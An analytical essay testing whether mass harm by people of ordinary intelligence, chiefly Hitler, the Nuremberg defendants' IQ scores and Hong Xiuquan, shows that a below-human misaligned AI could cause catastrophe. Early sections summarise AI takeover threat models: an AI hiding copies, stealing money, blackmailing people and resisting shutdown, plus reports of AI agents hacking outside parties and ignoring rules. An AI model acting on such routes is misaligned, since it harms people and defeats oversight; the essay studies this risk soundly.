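# Mass harm by people of ordinary intelligence as an analogy for misaligned AI below human level

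## The argument and its terms

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how capable an AI system would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Much of their literature deals with superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any person. Some writers argue that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject, might cause a catastrophe without being superhuman. They point out that people within the normal human range of intelligence have killed thousands of others, and in a few cases millions.

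### Three statements of the argument

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this argument in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, and in an excerpt published in Nautilus as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). He was answering the objection that an AI without robots can produce only words, pictures and sounds, and so has no obvious way to act on the physical world. Ord replied that words are exactly what taking control requires. "The most damaging people in history have not been the strongest," he wrote. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained control over large parts of the world by persuading millions of others to do the fighting. An AI that can entice or coerce people into doing its physical work therefore needs no robots.

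Ord went on to sketch a possible route to power. The AI hides thousands of copies of itself on badly secured computers, takes over millions more machines, steals money through them, and gains human help by payment, blackmail or propaganda. By then it has the power of a well-funded criminal underworld and is much harder to destroy. Ord pointed out that hackers and criminals have already done all of these things over the internet, so human ability is enough up to this stage. The last stage, gaining control of the world, relies on more than that. Ord suggested that the AI could manipulate the leaders of great powers, but also that it could raise its own intelligence far beyond the human level.

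*Superintelligence FAQ* (Scott Alexander, 2016), an introduction for lay readers, had already used Hitler in a similar way. Alexander asked what harm a single superintelligence could do, given that one person dropped among lions without tools would die. He answered that the AI, unlike that person, would have all of human civilisation to work on. He argued that persuasion is a skill, though a different one from proving theorems, and that Hitler used oratory and a grasp of people's prejudices "to take over a continent". On his account, a superintelligence should manage at least as much, so Hitler is a lower bound on the harm a superintelligent persuader could do. Alexander also gave the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified designer of Bitcoin, who turned one post on an internet forum into a fortune of billions of dollars.

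Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, came closest to dropping superintelligence from the argument. He reasoned that superintelligence worries people because it is assumed to have the abilities needed to take over the world, so an AI with only those abilities would be just as much of a concern. He called such an AI a "dumb" AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can handle the wide range of tasks people can). His list of "crucial capabilities" included manipulating people, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and he added that the level an AI would need in each depends on the defences it meets. He made the comparison with people in a single sentence, saying that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war, "no superhuman smarts needed".

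Ord's dictators got their power from followers, people who carry out a leader's aims under that leader's direction. Sotala's nuclear commander has power through a position, meaning an office, job or legal authority that gives its holder control over people or machines. The difference matters for AI because an owner can simply give a system a position. Sotala listed reasons an owner might do this, including commercial pressure, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation. He also imagined an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it.

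### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People of ordinary intelligence have killed very large numbers of others, or taken control of whole countries.
2. Their intelligence was a minor cause of what they did. Position, followers, persistence and luck did most of the work.
3. An AI system could obtain the same advantages, or substitutes for them.
4. Some AI systems may be misaligned, with aims that mass harm or the seizure of power would serve.
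5. Conclusion: a misaligned AI could do harm on that scale without superhuman intelligence.

Ordinary intelligence here means any level of intelligence found among people, including levels well above average. Persistence means continuing or repeating an attempt after failure.

A separate literature covers premise 4. Ord argues for it on the grounds that nobody can yet write down human values in full or infer them reliably from behaviour, and that a system built to maximise reward has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, since shutdown would cut off the reward. History is relevant only to the other three premises, which is where the analogy can fail.

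Every human being counts as ordinary under the definition just given, so the useful question is where in the human range these people stood. Alexander's own examples are awkward for the claim that they were ordinary, because he credited Hitler with skill at oratory and called Nakamoto's design brilliant. A person may be unremarkable in most respects and still be close to the human maximum in the one ability that mattered.

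Whether intelligence was a minor cause is harder to settle, because we would need to know whether a less intelligent person in the same place, with the same followers and the same luck, would have done as much harm. The historical record is also skewed toward movements that succeeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), one of the earliest writers on AI risk, remarked in a different context that history books focus on the movements that had an impact and neglect the vast majority that came to nothing. Inferring what success requires from successes alone is an error called selection on the outcome.

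Every dictator had many human allies, and critics of the analogy reply that a misaligned AI would lack them. An actor's allies are all those whose help it relies on, whether they are followers, partners with their own aims, hired hands or people who do not know what they are helping.

### From human level to below it

The conclusion applies to an AI at the human level but not to one below it, though it is easy to assume that it covers both.

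Ord and Alexander both argued that because people have done great harm with human intelligence, something far more intelligent could do at least as much. Ord explicitly drew his conclusion "for new entities whose intelligence vastly exceeds our own". This inference assumes little more than that, other things being equal, extra ability never makes an actor less dangerous. Neither writer reasoned from what people did to what a less capable system could do, which requires a different kind of evidence.

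The capability floor for a given harm, F, is the lowest level of ability at which an actor could cause it in given circumstances. If a person of ability *a* caused the harm, F is no higher than *a*, but it could be equal to *a* or far below it. An AI of lower ability *b* could therefore be on either side of the floor. To show that *b* is enough, one has to show that the person had more ability than the harm required. Evidence of this might be a plan that succeeded despite the person's bad mistakes, or other people of clearly lower ability who did the same thing from the same starting point.

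The floor depends on a person's circumstances as much as on any other factor. The floor for starting a nuclear war is low for a head of state with a nuclear arsenal, but too high for almost everyone else to reach.

A subhuman AI, as the term is used here, falls short of a capable adult in some of the abilities that large-scale harm requires, even if it exceeds people in others. Sotala's "dumb" AGI may not be subhuman in this sense, because by stipulation it has every ability that a takeover requires. The harder case is a system that does fall short in one of the necessary abilities. For such a system to do great harm, either the harm must require less ability than human performance suggests, or the system must make up the difference through its position, allies, persistence, luck, or unusual strength in another ability.

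### Two senses of intelligence and two kinds of harm

The word "intelligence" has two meanings in this debate. Test intelligence is what IQ tests measure: reasoning, memory and speed on set problems. IQ scores have a population mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130. Goal-achieving ability, the broader sense common in writing about AI, is success at reaching one's aims across many settings. Nerve, patience and a feel for other people contribute to it, but IQ tests barely measure them.

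The argument fails if it switches between the two senses of intelligence midway. If intelligence means goal-achieving ability, then a man who took over a continent had a great deal of it almost by definition, and his case is not evidence about weaker actors. If it means test intelligence, one can check premise 1 against scores where they exist. But a finding that test intelligence mattered little would be only modestly alarming, because the abilities that did matter might be ones that AI systems lack. The fair way to make the argument is to use test intelligence in premises 1 and 2, and then ask in each case what else the person was good at.

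Mass-casualty harm and takeover are also different outcomes. Mass-casualty harm is the killing of large numbers of people, whether or not the killer gains anything by it or even survives. Takeover is lasting control over a society or the whole world. Ord was writing about takeover, whereas Sotala's commander causes mass-casualty harm and might well die in the war he starts. Someone who only wants to kill doesn't need to hold or govern anything afterwards, so the capability floor for killing should be lower. No individual has ever controlled the whole world, so Ord's precedent on that scale is the human species, which grew from fewer than a million individuals and gained decisive control over its own future.

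The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Sotala added a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defined a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being across the globe and kill ten million people or more. An AI with a major strategic advantage could do that much damage and still fail to take over the world.

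Sotala argues that an AI might attack even when it would probably lose, if it has rivals. An AI without rivals does best to wait until it is strong enough to win. When there are several AI systems, waiting gives another one time to act first, and a system with a slim chance of winning may attack early because its chance would be slimmer later. Weak systems could therefore be the ones that attack, which is part of why their abilities matter.

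Ten million deaths is a high threshold for the historical cases. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, roughly 0.03 percent of that number, while the war that Hitler began killed several times ten million. Cases involving individuals and small groups therefore offer some evidence of how little ability it takes to kill hundreds or thousands, but the evidence for harm on Sotala's scale comes from leaders with enormous followings.

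### Moore's Law of Mad Science

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed capability floor, but Yudkowsky suggested, half in jest, that it falls over time. Under his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every eighteen months. The line comes from the 2006 draft of Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The name refers to Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, every eighteen months in the popular version.

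At that point in the chapter, Yudkowsky was arguing that more computing power lets people build an AI with less understanding of what they are doing, but does not help them make it safe. The IQ in his joke is therefore that of a human with the tools of the day. The joke applies to a misaligned AI of modest ability only if the AI could also get and use such tools.

Taken literally, the rule lowers the threshold by 15 IQ points, or one standard deviation, every 22.5 years, and would have lowered it by about 13 points since the draft. Yudkowsky gave no starting value, so we can't calculate when the threshold would reach ordinary people. From a start of 200, it would take 150 years to fall to 100. But the number of people above the threshold grows much faster than the threshold falls. On a normal distribution, about one person in 31,600 scores above 160 and about one in 740 scores above 145,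 so a drop from 160 to 145 would multiply the number of people who could destroy the world by more than forty. IQ tests are unreliable at these levels, so the figures illustrate only the general pattern.

The rule holds only if people are limited by test intelligence, rather than by money, materials, access or a shortage of willing helpers, and if defences do not catch up. Yudkowsky thought defences usually lag. He noted that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. Sotala's remark about defences allows for the opposite, since an attacker needs more ability wherever defences have improved.

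There is also no obvious reason for the drops to come at a steady rate. In *open problems in the law of mad science*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Quinn took the idea seriously but thought it vague, and found it implausible that the size and timing of the drops had stayed constant through history. Quinn guessed that economic growth mostly drives them. Quinn also compared the rule with Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, describing the hypothesis as the question of what would happen if nuclear weapons cost a dollar and fitted in a pocket. The law of mad science is a stronger claim, that the price and size are in fact falling.

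If Yudkowsky's joke is even roughly right, comparable harm would take less ability today than it did in old cases. But he offered no data for it, and a trend with no known starting point cannot show that the minimum ability required has already dropped below the human level.

### Uneven abilities in late 2026

Current AI systems do not have a single place on a scale of intelligence, though the phrase "below the human level" suggests such a scale. Alexander drew one for illustration, with rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the average person at 100 and Einstein at 200, but warned that IQ does not work like that.

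AI models now prove major theorems. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes an OpenAI system that produced new mathematical results with proofs others could check independently, and notes that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside parties during testing. Yet *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. It cites an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and $3,000 of credit for running the model. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who had written the two papers rejected the results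 outright. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar split when it extended its tests to longer and more open-ended work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. The divide has exceptions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports an earlier experiment from the project behind the two-paper test, in which an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's store with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had put some credentials.

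How the research agents failed matters more to the historical analogy than the fact that they failed. Kirgis and colleagues report that both agents abandoned their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both finished with hours left and less than half of their credit spent, although the papers did not meet the agents' own bar for success. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring. These are weaknesses in persistence and in carrying out a long plan, the abilities to which premise 2 attributes much of what people like Hitler did. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The main runs also used Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken, so the weakness may already be smaller. While it lasts, a system can be better than nearly everyone at mathematics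 and still be below human level in the abilities that matter to this argument.

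## Hitler and the Nazi leaders tested at Nuremberg

Ord and Alexander both used Hitler as an example, so his case is a natural place to start checking premise 2, that intelligence was a minor cause of the harm. Nobody gave Hitler an intelligence test, but after the war an American psychologist tested 21 men who had served his regime and were now held by the Allies in the prison at Nuremberg.

### The tests

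The Allies chose 24 prominent Nazis for the first Nuremberg trial, and 21 of them appeared in court. Robert Ley, who had run the German Labour Front, hanged himself before the trial began. The industrialist Gustav Krupp was too ill to attend, and Martin Bormann, Hitler's secretary, was missing.

*Anatomy of Malice* (Dimsdale, 2013), a lecture on the examinations, describes how two Americans shared the work. Douglas Kelley, the prison psychiatrist, designed the testing programme but spoke no German. Gustave Gilbert, a psychologist fluent in German, gave the intelligence tests. According to The Paris Review's *The Nazi Mind*, Gilbert had trained in social psychology and had little experience of diagnostic testing.

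Gilbert used a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue scale. *Hebb and Cattell*, a history of two psychologists' work on intelligence, explains that the scale, published in 1939, suited adults better than earlier tests, which were based on a test for schoolchildren. It combined verbal tasks, such as repeating a string of digits, with practical ones, such as copying a pattern in coloured blocks. Famous Trials, a website on landmark court cases, lists each man's score and outcome.

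| Defendant | Office | IQ | Outcome at Nuremberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schacht | Central bank president, economics minister | 143 | Acquitted |
| Seyss-Inquart | Commissioner for the occupied Netherlands | 141 | Death |
| Göring | Head of the air force | 138 | Death |
| Dönitz | Admiral, later head of the navy | 138 | 10 years |
| Papen | Chancellor before Hitler, then vice-chancellor | 134 | Acquitted |
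| Raeder | Head of the navy before Dönitz | 134 | Life |
| Frank | Governor-general of occupied Poland | 130 | Death |
| Fritzsche | Head of radio propaganda | 130 | Acquitted |
| Schirach | Hitler Youth leader | 130 | 20 years |
| Keitel | Chief of staff, high command | 129 | Death |
| Ribbentrop | Foreign minister | 129 | Death |
| Speer | Armaments minister | 128 | 20 years |
| Jodl | Chief of operations, high command | 127 | Death |
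| Rosenberg | Minister for the occupied East | 127 | Death |
| Neurath | Foreign minister until 1938 | 125 | 15 years |
| Frick | Interior minister | 124 | Death |
| Funk | Economics minister | 124 | Life |
| Hess | Deputy party leader | 120 | Life |
| Sauckel | Chief of slave labour recruitment | 118 | Death |
| Kaltenbrunner | Head of the security police | 113 | Death |
| Streicher | Newspaper editor | 106 | Death |

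The 21 men's mean IQ was 128, nearly two standard deviations above the population average, and 19 of them scored above 115. Streicher scored lowest, at 106. About one person in three scores higher than that, though Nuremberg.media, a popular site about the trials, describes his score as considerably above average. Illness does not seem to explain why he scored lowest. Delay, Krasnushkin and Schroeder (1945), in *Report of Examination of Defendant Streicher*, unanimously found him sane and fit to defend himself.

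### How unusual the scores were

Nine of the 21 defendants tested (42.9 percent) scored 130 or above. About 2.3 percent of the population scores that high, so such scores were roughly 19 times as common among the defendants.

The ratio is sensitive to the cutoff, because three of the nine scored exactly 130. If each had scored one point lower, the ratio would have been about 12. The Vintage News (2016) reports that the test's own top category, "very superior", began at 128 and included 2.2 percent of people. Twelve defendants reached that level, which gives a ratio of 26, and the group was extremely unusual on any of these counts.

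There is reason to doubt the individual scores. Gilbert gave a German translation of a test scaled on Americans, and psychologists did not standardise a Wechsler test on Germans until 1956. Translating a question can make it easier or harder, so the same number of correct answers might not have meant the same thing in German as in English.

The scores are also corrected for age by comparing each man with others of the same age, because performance on such tests declines as people get older. Nuremberg.media puts the uncorrected level of the older men, including Schacht, Papen, Raeder and Streicher, 15 to 20 percent lower. On that estimate, Schacht's 143 becomes 114 to 122. The corrected figure shows how rare a man's score was among his contemporaries, while the uncorrected figure is closer to how well he could reason when he was tested. These men had done most of their work for the regime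 when they were younger, however.

Prison conditions could have lowered the scores. The defendants lived in solitary cells with the light always on and a guard always watching, as The Paris Review recounts, and they were on trial for their lives, as Jewish Review of Books' *Psychology at Nuremberg* points out. Hess's score could also have depended on when he was tested, because his mental state changed markedly during his captivity. A medical report to the tribunal, reproduced by the online archive PHDN, cited Gilbert's examination as evidence that Hess's intelligence was normal and in some respects above average. Gilbert later reported, in PHDN's *Report of Prison Psychologist*, that the number of digits Hess could repeat fell from seven to four as his amnesia returned. Repeating digits is one of the tasks in the Wechsler-Bellevue.

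On the other hand, the defendants had little else to do and tried hard. Dimsdale said they enjoyed the tests and competed over their IQs, and according to Nuremberg.media, Göring was so offended at coming third that he demanded a retest. It is hard to say how these influences balance out. But for the group to have been only as intelligent as the general population, their scores would have to be 28 points too high on average, which seems very unlikely.

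### Why high scores do not explain their rise

The ratio of 19 compares the defendants with the general population, but the Allies chose them because they had held high office, which in most countries goes disproportionately to people who do well at school and in exams. A better comparison would be with ministers, admirals and central bankers who never served a murderous government. If those officials scored about as well, the Nuremberg results would reflect high office in general rather than anything particular to the Nazis.

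Germany had about 65 million people in 1933, and about 1.5 million of them, or 2.3 percent, would have had high IQ scores. Almost none of them rose to the top of the regime, so a high IQ could at most have been one condition among many.

Several of the cleverest defendants had been prominent before Hitler took power. Schacht ran the central bank in the 1920s, Raeder took command of the navy in 1928, and Papen was chancellor in 1932. Eight of the 21 had joined the Nazi Party by 1925, when it was still small: Göring, Hess, Rosenberg, Streicher, Frank, Frick, Sauckel and Schirach. Their mean score was 124, compared with 130 for the other thirteen. With groups this small the gap could be chance, but the early members who helped build the movement do not appear to have been more intelligent than the rest.

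The higher scorers did not clearly do more harm. The eleven men sentenced to death averaged 126, and the other ten averaged 131. The three acquitted men all scored at least 130. Sentences are a crude measure of harm, and because nearly all the men scored well, comparing them can't show what would happen at much lower scores. But Kaltenbrunner, who scored 113, headed the organisation that ran the secret police and much of the genocide. Given his appointment and the staff that came with it, the role required a test score of no more than 113, which about one person in five exceeds.

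Kelley and Gilbert disagreed about what kind of people the defendants were. Gilbert thought they were narcissistic psychopaths. Kelley described them as strong, aggressive and egocentric men who had been given a chance to seize power, and said that people like them could be found behind big desks in any country. Both relied partly on the Rorschach test, in which a person says what a series of inkblots look like. *Rorschach Tests at the Nuremberg Trials* (Neuroskeptic, 2015) describes how the Rorschach specialist Molly Harrower later mixed the defendants' answers with those of other people, including Unitarian ministers, and asked ten experts to pick out the war criminals. The experts did no better than chance. The test was also a poor measure of intelligence. Gilbert concluded from it that Göring was of average intelligence, despite his IQ score of 138.

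Göring complained that "the four real conspirators", Hitler, Himmler, Bormann and Goebbels, were missing from the trial. He had an interest in shifting the blame, but those four were at the centre of the regime, and the test scores leave them out.

### What is known of Hitler's own ability

Hitler repeated his first year of secondary school in Linz and left school at 16 without a final certificate. The Academy of Fine Arts in Vienna rejected him in 1907 and 1908. A poor school record is weak evidence of low intelligence, since it depends so much on effort. His former teacher Eduard Huemer described him in 1923 as definitely gifted, though in a one-sided way, and as lazy and unable to accept discipline.

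In *Hitler 1889–1936: Hubris* (1998), the historian Ian Kershaw judged that Hitler was certainly not unintelligent. Kershaw credited him with a sharp mind and an exceptionally retentive memory, which impressed experienced diplomats as well as flatterers. Hitler was known for reciting technical details of weapons to his generals, and he would probably have done well on Gilbert's memory tasks. But a good memory does not show that he reasoned well, and there is no sound way to turn such impressions into a test score. Wartime psychologists had no better evidence. Murray, of the Harvard Psychological Clinic, wrote a long analysis of Hitler's personality for the US government and predicted how he would behave as the Allies advanced, but he had to work from a distance.

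Hitler's most unusual ability was public speaking, which IQ tests do not measure. Even his opponents acknowledged his skill. Kershaw nevertheless explained Hitler's power mainly by what millions of Germans hoped for from a leader and by the willingness of the country's elites to use him.

Dibben (1965), in a thesis on the fall of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, gave more weight to Hitler himself. She argued that disorder does not inevitably produce a totalitarian state, and that the sort of regime that follows depends on the character and ideology of whoever exploits the disorder. This is compatible with premise 2. Hitler's hatred of Jews and his wish to conquer the East greatly affected who died and how many, but a man of higher or lower intelligence could have had the same aims.

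### From army speaker to party leader

Hitler was 30 and had no profession when the army discovered his talent for public speaking. In the summer of 1919 Captain Karl Mayr, who ran an army propaganda unit in Munich, sent him on a political course. One of the lecturers noticed Hitler's effect on the other students and told Mayr, who had Hitler lecture soldiers on the dangers of communism. That September Hitler attended a meeting of the German Workers' Party, a tiny nationalist group, as an observer for Mayr, and the party's leader invited him to join. He drew large audiences for the party while still on the army's payroll. By the summer of 1921 the party, now called the National Socialist German Workers' Party, depended on him so heavily that he could demand sole control of it.

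Hitler's first attempt to take power was a fiasco. On 8 November 1923 he and his armed followers burst into a Munich beer hall and captured the leaders of the Bavarian government. The rebels failed to secure the main army barracks, and Hitler's ally General Erich Ludendorff released the captives on their word of honour. They then turned against the coup. The next day the police fired on Hitler's marching column, and a bullet instantly killed Max Erwin von Scheubner-Richter, who was walking arm in arm with him. Kershaw remarked that history would have taken a different course if the bullet had passed a foot to the right.

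The court that tried Hitler for high treason could have ended his career, but it gave him the minimum sentence of five years, with the prospect of early parole. He was still an Austrian citizen, and the law called for deporting foreigners guilty of treason. The judges declined to apply it because, in their view, he thought and felt like a German. He was free by 20 December 1924, after about thirteen months in custody.

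Hitler concluded that he could not beat the army and would have to win votes instead. He refounded the party in February 1925 and spent the next few years building branches across Germany under his personal authority. In the election of May 1928, the party still won only 2.6 percent of the vote.

Five years of speeches had won the Nazis few votes, but their support grew rapidly during the Depression. The coalition government collapsed in 1930 over how to pay for unemployment insurance, and unemployment passed six million in the winter of 1931–32. The Nazi share of the vote jumped to 18.3 percent in September 1930 and to 37.3 percent in July 1932, fourteen times what it had been four years earlier. Hitler's abilities can hardly have changed much in that time, so most of the increase must have had other causes.

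Hitler's persistence mattered, because it meant the party already had a national organisation when the crisis came. But the same persistence had looked futile in 1928, and other agitators of the 1920s kept going and got nowhere. Crediting his success to persistence without counting them would be selection on the outcome.

### The bargain of January 1933

Hitler never won a majority in a free election. In spring 1932 he ran for president and lost to the incumbent, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, by 37 percent to 53. In the parliamentary election of November 1932 his party lost two million votes and fell to 33.1 percent, and it was short of money. In December Gregor Strasser, who ran the party's organisation, resigned after quarrelling with Hitler over whether to join a government without Hitler as chancellor.

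Hitler's rivals helped him into office. Papen had lost the chancellorship to General Kurt von Schleicher and wanted to bring Schleicher down. On 4 January 1933 he met Hitler at a banker's house in Cologne to discuss a joint government. Hindenburg had twice refused to make Hitler chancellor, but Papen and others close to the president now persuaded him that conservatives could control Hitler. Hindenburg appointed him on 30 January. Papen became vice-chancellor, and Frick and Göring were the only other Nazis in a cabinet dominated by conservatives. Papen told a sceptical friend that within two months they would have pushed Hitler so far into a corner that he would squeak.

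Henry Ashby Turner, in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996), argued that Hitler's appointment as chancellor was far from inevitable and depended on the errors and personal grudges of a handful of men. Kershaw likewise argued that miscalculations by people with access to the president contributed more to it than anything Hitler did. Hitler contributed mainly by holding out for the chancellorship, a gamble that nearly failed. In August 1932 he turned down the vice-chancellorship, against the advice of some in his party, and he kept insisting on the top post as his votes declined.

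Papen scored 134 and still made the disastrous misjudgement of backing Hitler's appointment as chancellor. Schacht, the highest scorer, backed it too. Whatever Hitler himself would have scored, he could draw on their intelligence. His case is therefore hard to use as evidence about weak actors, because much of the ability behind the regime's crimes belonged to his allies and subordinates. An AI without such people would have to supply that ability itself.

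### What changed once he held the state

Before he became chancellor, Hitler had controlled only a party. As chancellor he also had the police, the civil service and the law, and he used them quickly. Göring took charge of the police in Prussia, by far the largest German state. On 27 February 1933 a fire destroyed the parliament building in Berlin. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech and protection against arrest, which the cabinet had presented as a defence against communist revolution. *The Nuremberg Diary* (Gilbert, 1947) records that Göring later told Gilbert that leaders can always win people over by telling them they are under attack and denouncing the pacifists.

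Even after the arrests that followed, the Nazis won only 43.9 percent of the vote in the election of 5 March. With the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding and armed Nazis surrounding the chamber, parliament voted on 23 March to let the cabinet make laws without it. Only the Social Democrats voted against. By mid-July the Nazi Party was the only legal party. When Hindenburg died in August 1934, Hitler took over the powers of the presidency and the armed forces swore a personal oath to him.

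Before 1933, street fighting between the Nazis and their opponents had killed hundreds of people. Within twelve years of Hitler's appointment as chancellor, the regime had murdered six million Jews and started a war that killed tens of millions of people. Hitler's intelligence was roughly the same throughout, so few historical comparisons come closer to changing an actor's position while keeping the actor the same. The one large complication is that the party also gained millions of members after January 1933, which makes it hard to separate the effect of his position from the effect of having more followers.

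Hitler needed only to make his general aims known and approve the largest decisions, and others worked out the rest. Kershaw called this "working towards the Führer", a phrase from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, an official in the Prussian agriculture ministry, who told his audience to do what Hitler would want without waiting for orders. Kershaw used it to explain how a ruler with irregular working habits and little interest in paperwork could preside over such a radical government. Officials competed to anticipate Hitler's wishes, and the more extreme proposals tended to win his favour.

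He also made serious mistakes, invading the Soviet Union in 1941 while Britain was still undefeated and declaring war on the United States that December. These decisions helped destroy his regime, but they also made the war much larger. He caused harm beyond the scale Sotala describes, yet his rule ended after twelve years. His case therefore supports the view that mass killing takes less skill than lasting control.

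### The attempts on his life in 1939 and 1944

Hitler marked each anniversary of the 1923 coup with a speech in the same Munich beer hall. Georg Elser, a carpenter working alone, hid a time bomb there for the speech of 8 November 1939. It exploded at 9.20 pm, thirteen minutes after Hitler had left, and killed eight people. Hitler usually spoke later and stayed longer, but fog had made it doubtful that he could fly back to Berlin, so he had started early to catch a train.

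The war was ten weeks old by then. Hitler had invaded Poland, but the attack on the Soviet Union and the systematic murder of Europe's Jews were still to come. Nobody knows how much of this Göring, Hitler's designated successor, would have carried out. He had been more reluctant than Hitler to go to war in 1939, though he was not a peaceful man. A change in the weather, which had nothing to do with Hitler's ability, may have affected whether millions of people died.

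On 20 July 1944 Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb in a briefcase under the table at a military briefing in Hitler's East Prussian headquarters. Another officer apparently moved the briefcase behind a thick table support. The explosion killed four people, but Hitler escaped with burst eardrums and minor injuries. Stauffenberg's conspirators in Berlin hesitated for hours before launching their coup, which collapsed that night once it became clear that Hitler was alive. The historian Rüdiger Overmans estimated that about 2.6 million German servicemen died between that day and the end of the war, close to half of all German military deaths.

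Hitler's survival in 1923, 1939 and 1944 supports the part of premise 2 about luck. It also makes his case a weaker precedent, because someone with the same ability and ambitions, starting from Munich in 1919, would probably have died or failed long before he could do comparable harm.

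## Hong Xiuquan and the Taiping Rebellion

Hong Xiuquan, a village schoolteacher in southern China, never held office in an existing state, unlike Hitler, who had taken one over before most of the deaths he caused. Hong failed the civil service examination four times, came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus, and founded a religious movement that fought the ruling Qing dynasty from 1850 to 1864. Historians usually put the war's death toll at 20 to 30 million, at least twice the ten million in Sotala's definition of a catastrophic risk.

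### Four failed examinations

Hong (1814–1864) came from a farming family of Hakka, a minority in south China with its own dialect. His relatives made sacrifices to send him to school, where within five or six years he learned to recite the Four Books, the core Confucian texts. He came first in the local preliminary round of the examinations. Passing the next round, held in Canton, earned a man the lowest degree, which he normally needed to compete for government office. Hong failed that round as a teenager and again in 1836, 1837 and 1843.

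Almost everyone who sat the local examinations failed. UC San Diego's *Brief Outline of XIXth-Century Chinese Civil Service Examinations* (2000) gives an empire-wide quota of about 25,000 passes per sitting in the first half of the nineteenth century. According to Elman's *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900* (2014), some 4.5 million men were sitting the local examinations by 1850. Those figures imply a pass rate of about 0.6 percent. A podcast newsletter, *The Qing Imperial Examination System*, puts the rate at around 1.5 percent.

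Even if Hong had ten times the average chance of passing at each sitting, the probability that he would fail all four times was 52 percent at the newsletter's pass rate and 79 percent at the lower one. His first three failures also came before he was 24, the average age at which successful candidates passed. The failures show only that he was probably not among the very best in the empire at writing a rigid form of essay. Given his early schooling and his first place in the preliminary round, he may well have been above average in test intelligence, although nobody measured it.

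Failing the examinations also does not explain why Hong rebelled. Elman describes how the examinations produced millions of educated men who failed repeatedly and became teachers, doctors, priests or merchants. The emperors worried that such men would rebel, but very few did, so Hong's case alone makes failed candidates look far more dangerous than they were.

### Visions and a doctrine

After his third failure, in 1837, Hong collapsed and lay delirious for days. He dreamed that he went up to heaven, where a bearded old man in a black dragon robe complained that people were worshipping demons. The old man, who was his father in the dream, gave him a sword and a seal to fight the demons, and an elder brother helped him.

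Hong had no explanation for the dream until 1843, when a visiting cousin prompted him to read some Christian tracts by Liang Fa, a Chinese convert. Hong had received them in Canton seven years earlier but had barely looked at them. He concluded that the old man was God, the elder brother was Jesus, and the demons were the idols in China's temples. He later called the Manchus demons too. They were the north-eastern people whose Qing dynasty had ruled China since 1644.

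The story of Hong's dream comes largely from his cousin Hong Rengan, a believer, who wrote it down in 1852 for Theodore Hamberg, a Swedish missionary in Hong Kong (Platt, 2012, *Autumn in the Heavenly Kingdom*). By then fifteen years had passed since the dream, and the movement was at war. The story may have become tidier and more Christian in the retelling.

Whatever Hong actually saw, the doctrine gave him an authority that neither learning nor rank could override. In 1861 the British missionary Joseph Edkins visited the rebel capital and tried to correct Hong's theology. Kilcourse, in *Instructing the Heavenly King*, argues that Hong refused in order to protect his view of the world and the personal authority that rested on his revelation, not because he was thinking irrationally. Hong seems to have understood quite well that his power depended on that revelation.

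### Feng Yunshan's congregation

Hong's first converts were relatives, including Feng Yunshan, who had also failed the examinations. In 1844 the two went to preach in Guangxi, a poor province to the west. Hong went home after some months and resumed teaching and writing religious tracts. Feng stayed, settled in the Thistle Mountain district, and organised his converts into the God Worshipping Society.

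In 1847 Hong studied in Canton with an American missionary, Issachar Roberts, and asked for baptism, but Roberts refused. If Roberts had agreed, Hong might have become a preacher's assistant, as his cousin later did in Hong Kong. Instead Hong set out to find Feng, lost all his belongings to bandits on the way, and reached Thistle Mountain that August. There he found a society of about 2,000 people who revered him as a prophet, although he had recruited few of them himself.

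Hong's movement gained many of its followers because of conditions in Guangxi that he had not caused. By 1850 China had more than 400 million people, and Macmillan's *Internal Problems*, a textbook chapter, describes shrinking farms, a surplus of labour that held wages down, and growing conflict over water and tenancy. Guangxi also had bandits in the hills, pirates on the rivers, famine at the end of the 1840s, and feuds over land between the Hakka and longer-settled Chinese. People who lost these feuds fled to the God Worshippers for protection. The dynasty had recently lost the Opium War to Britain and could do little to keep order.

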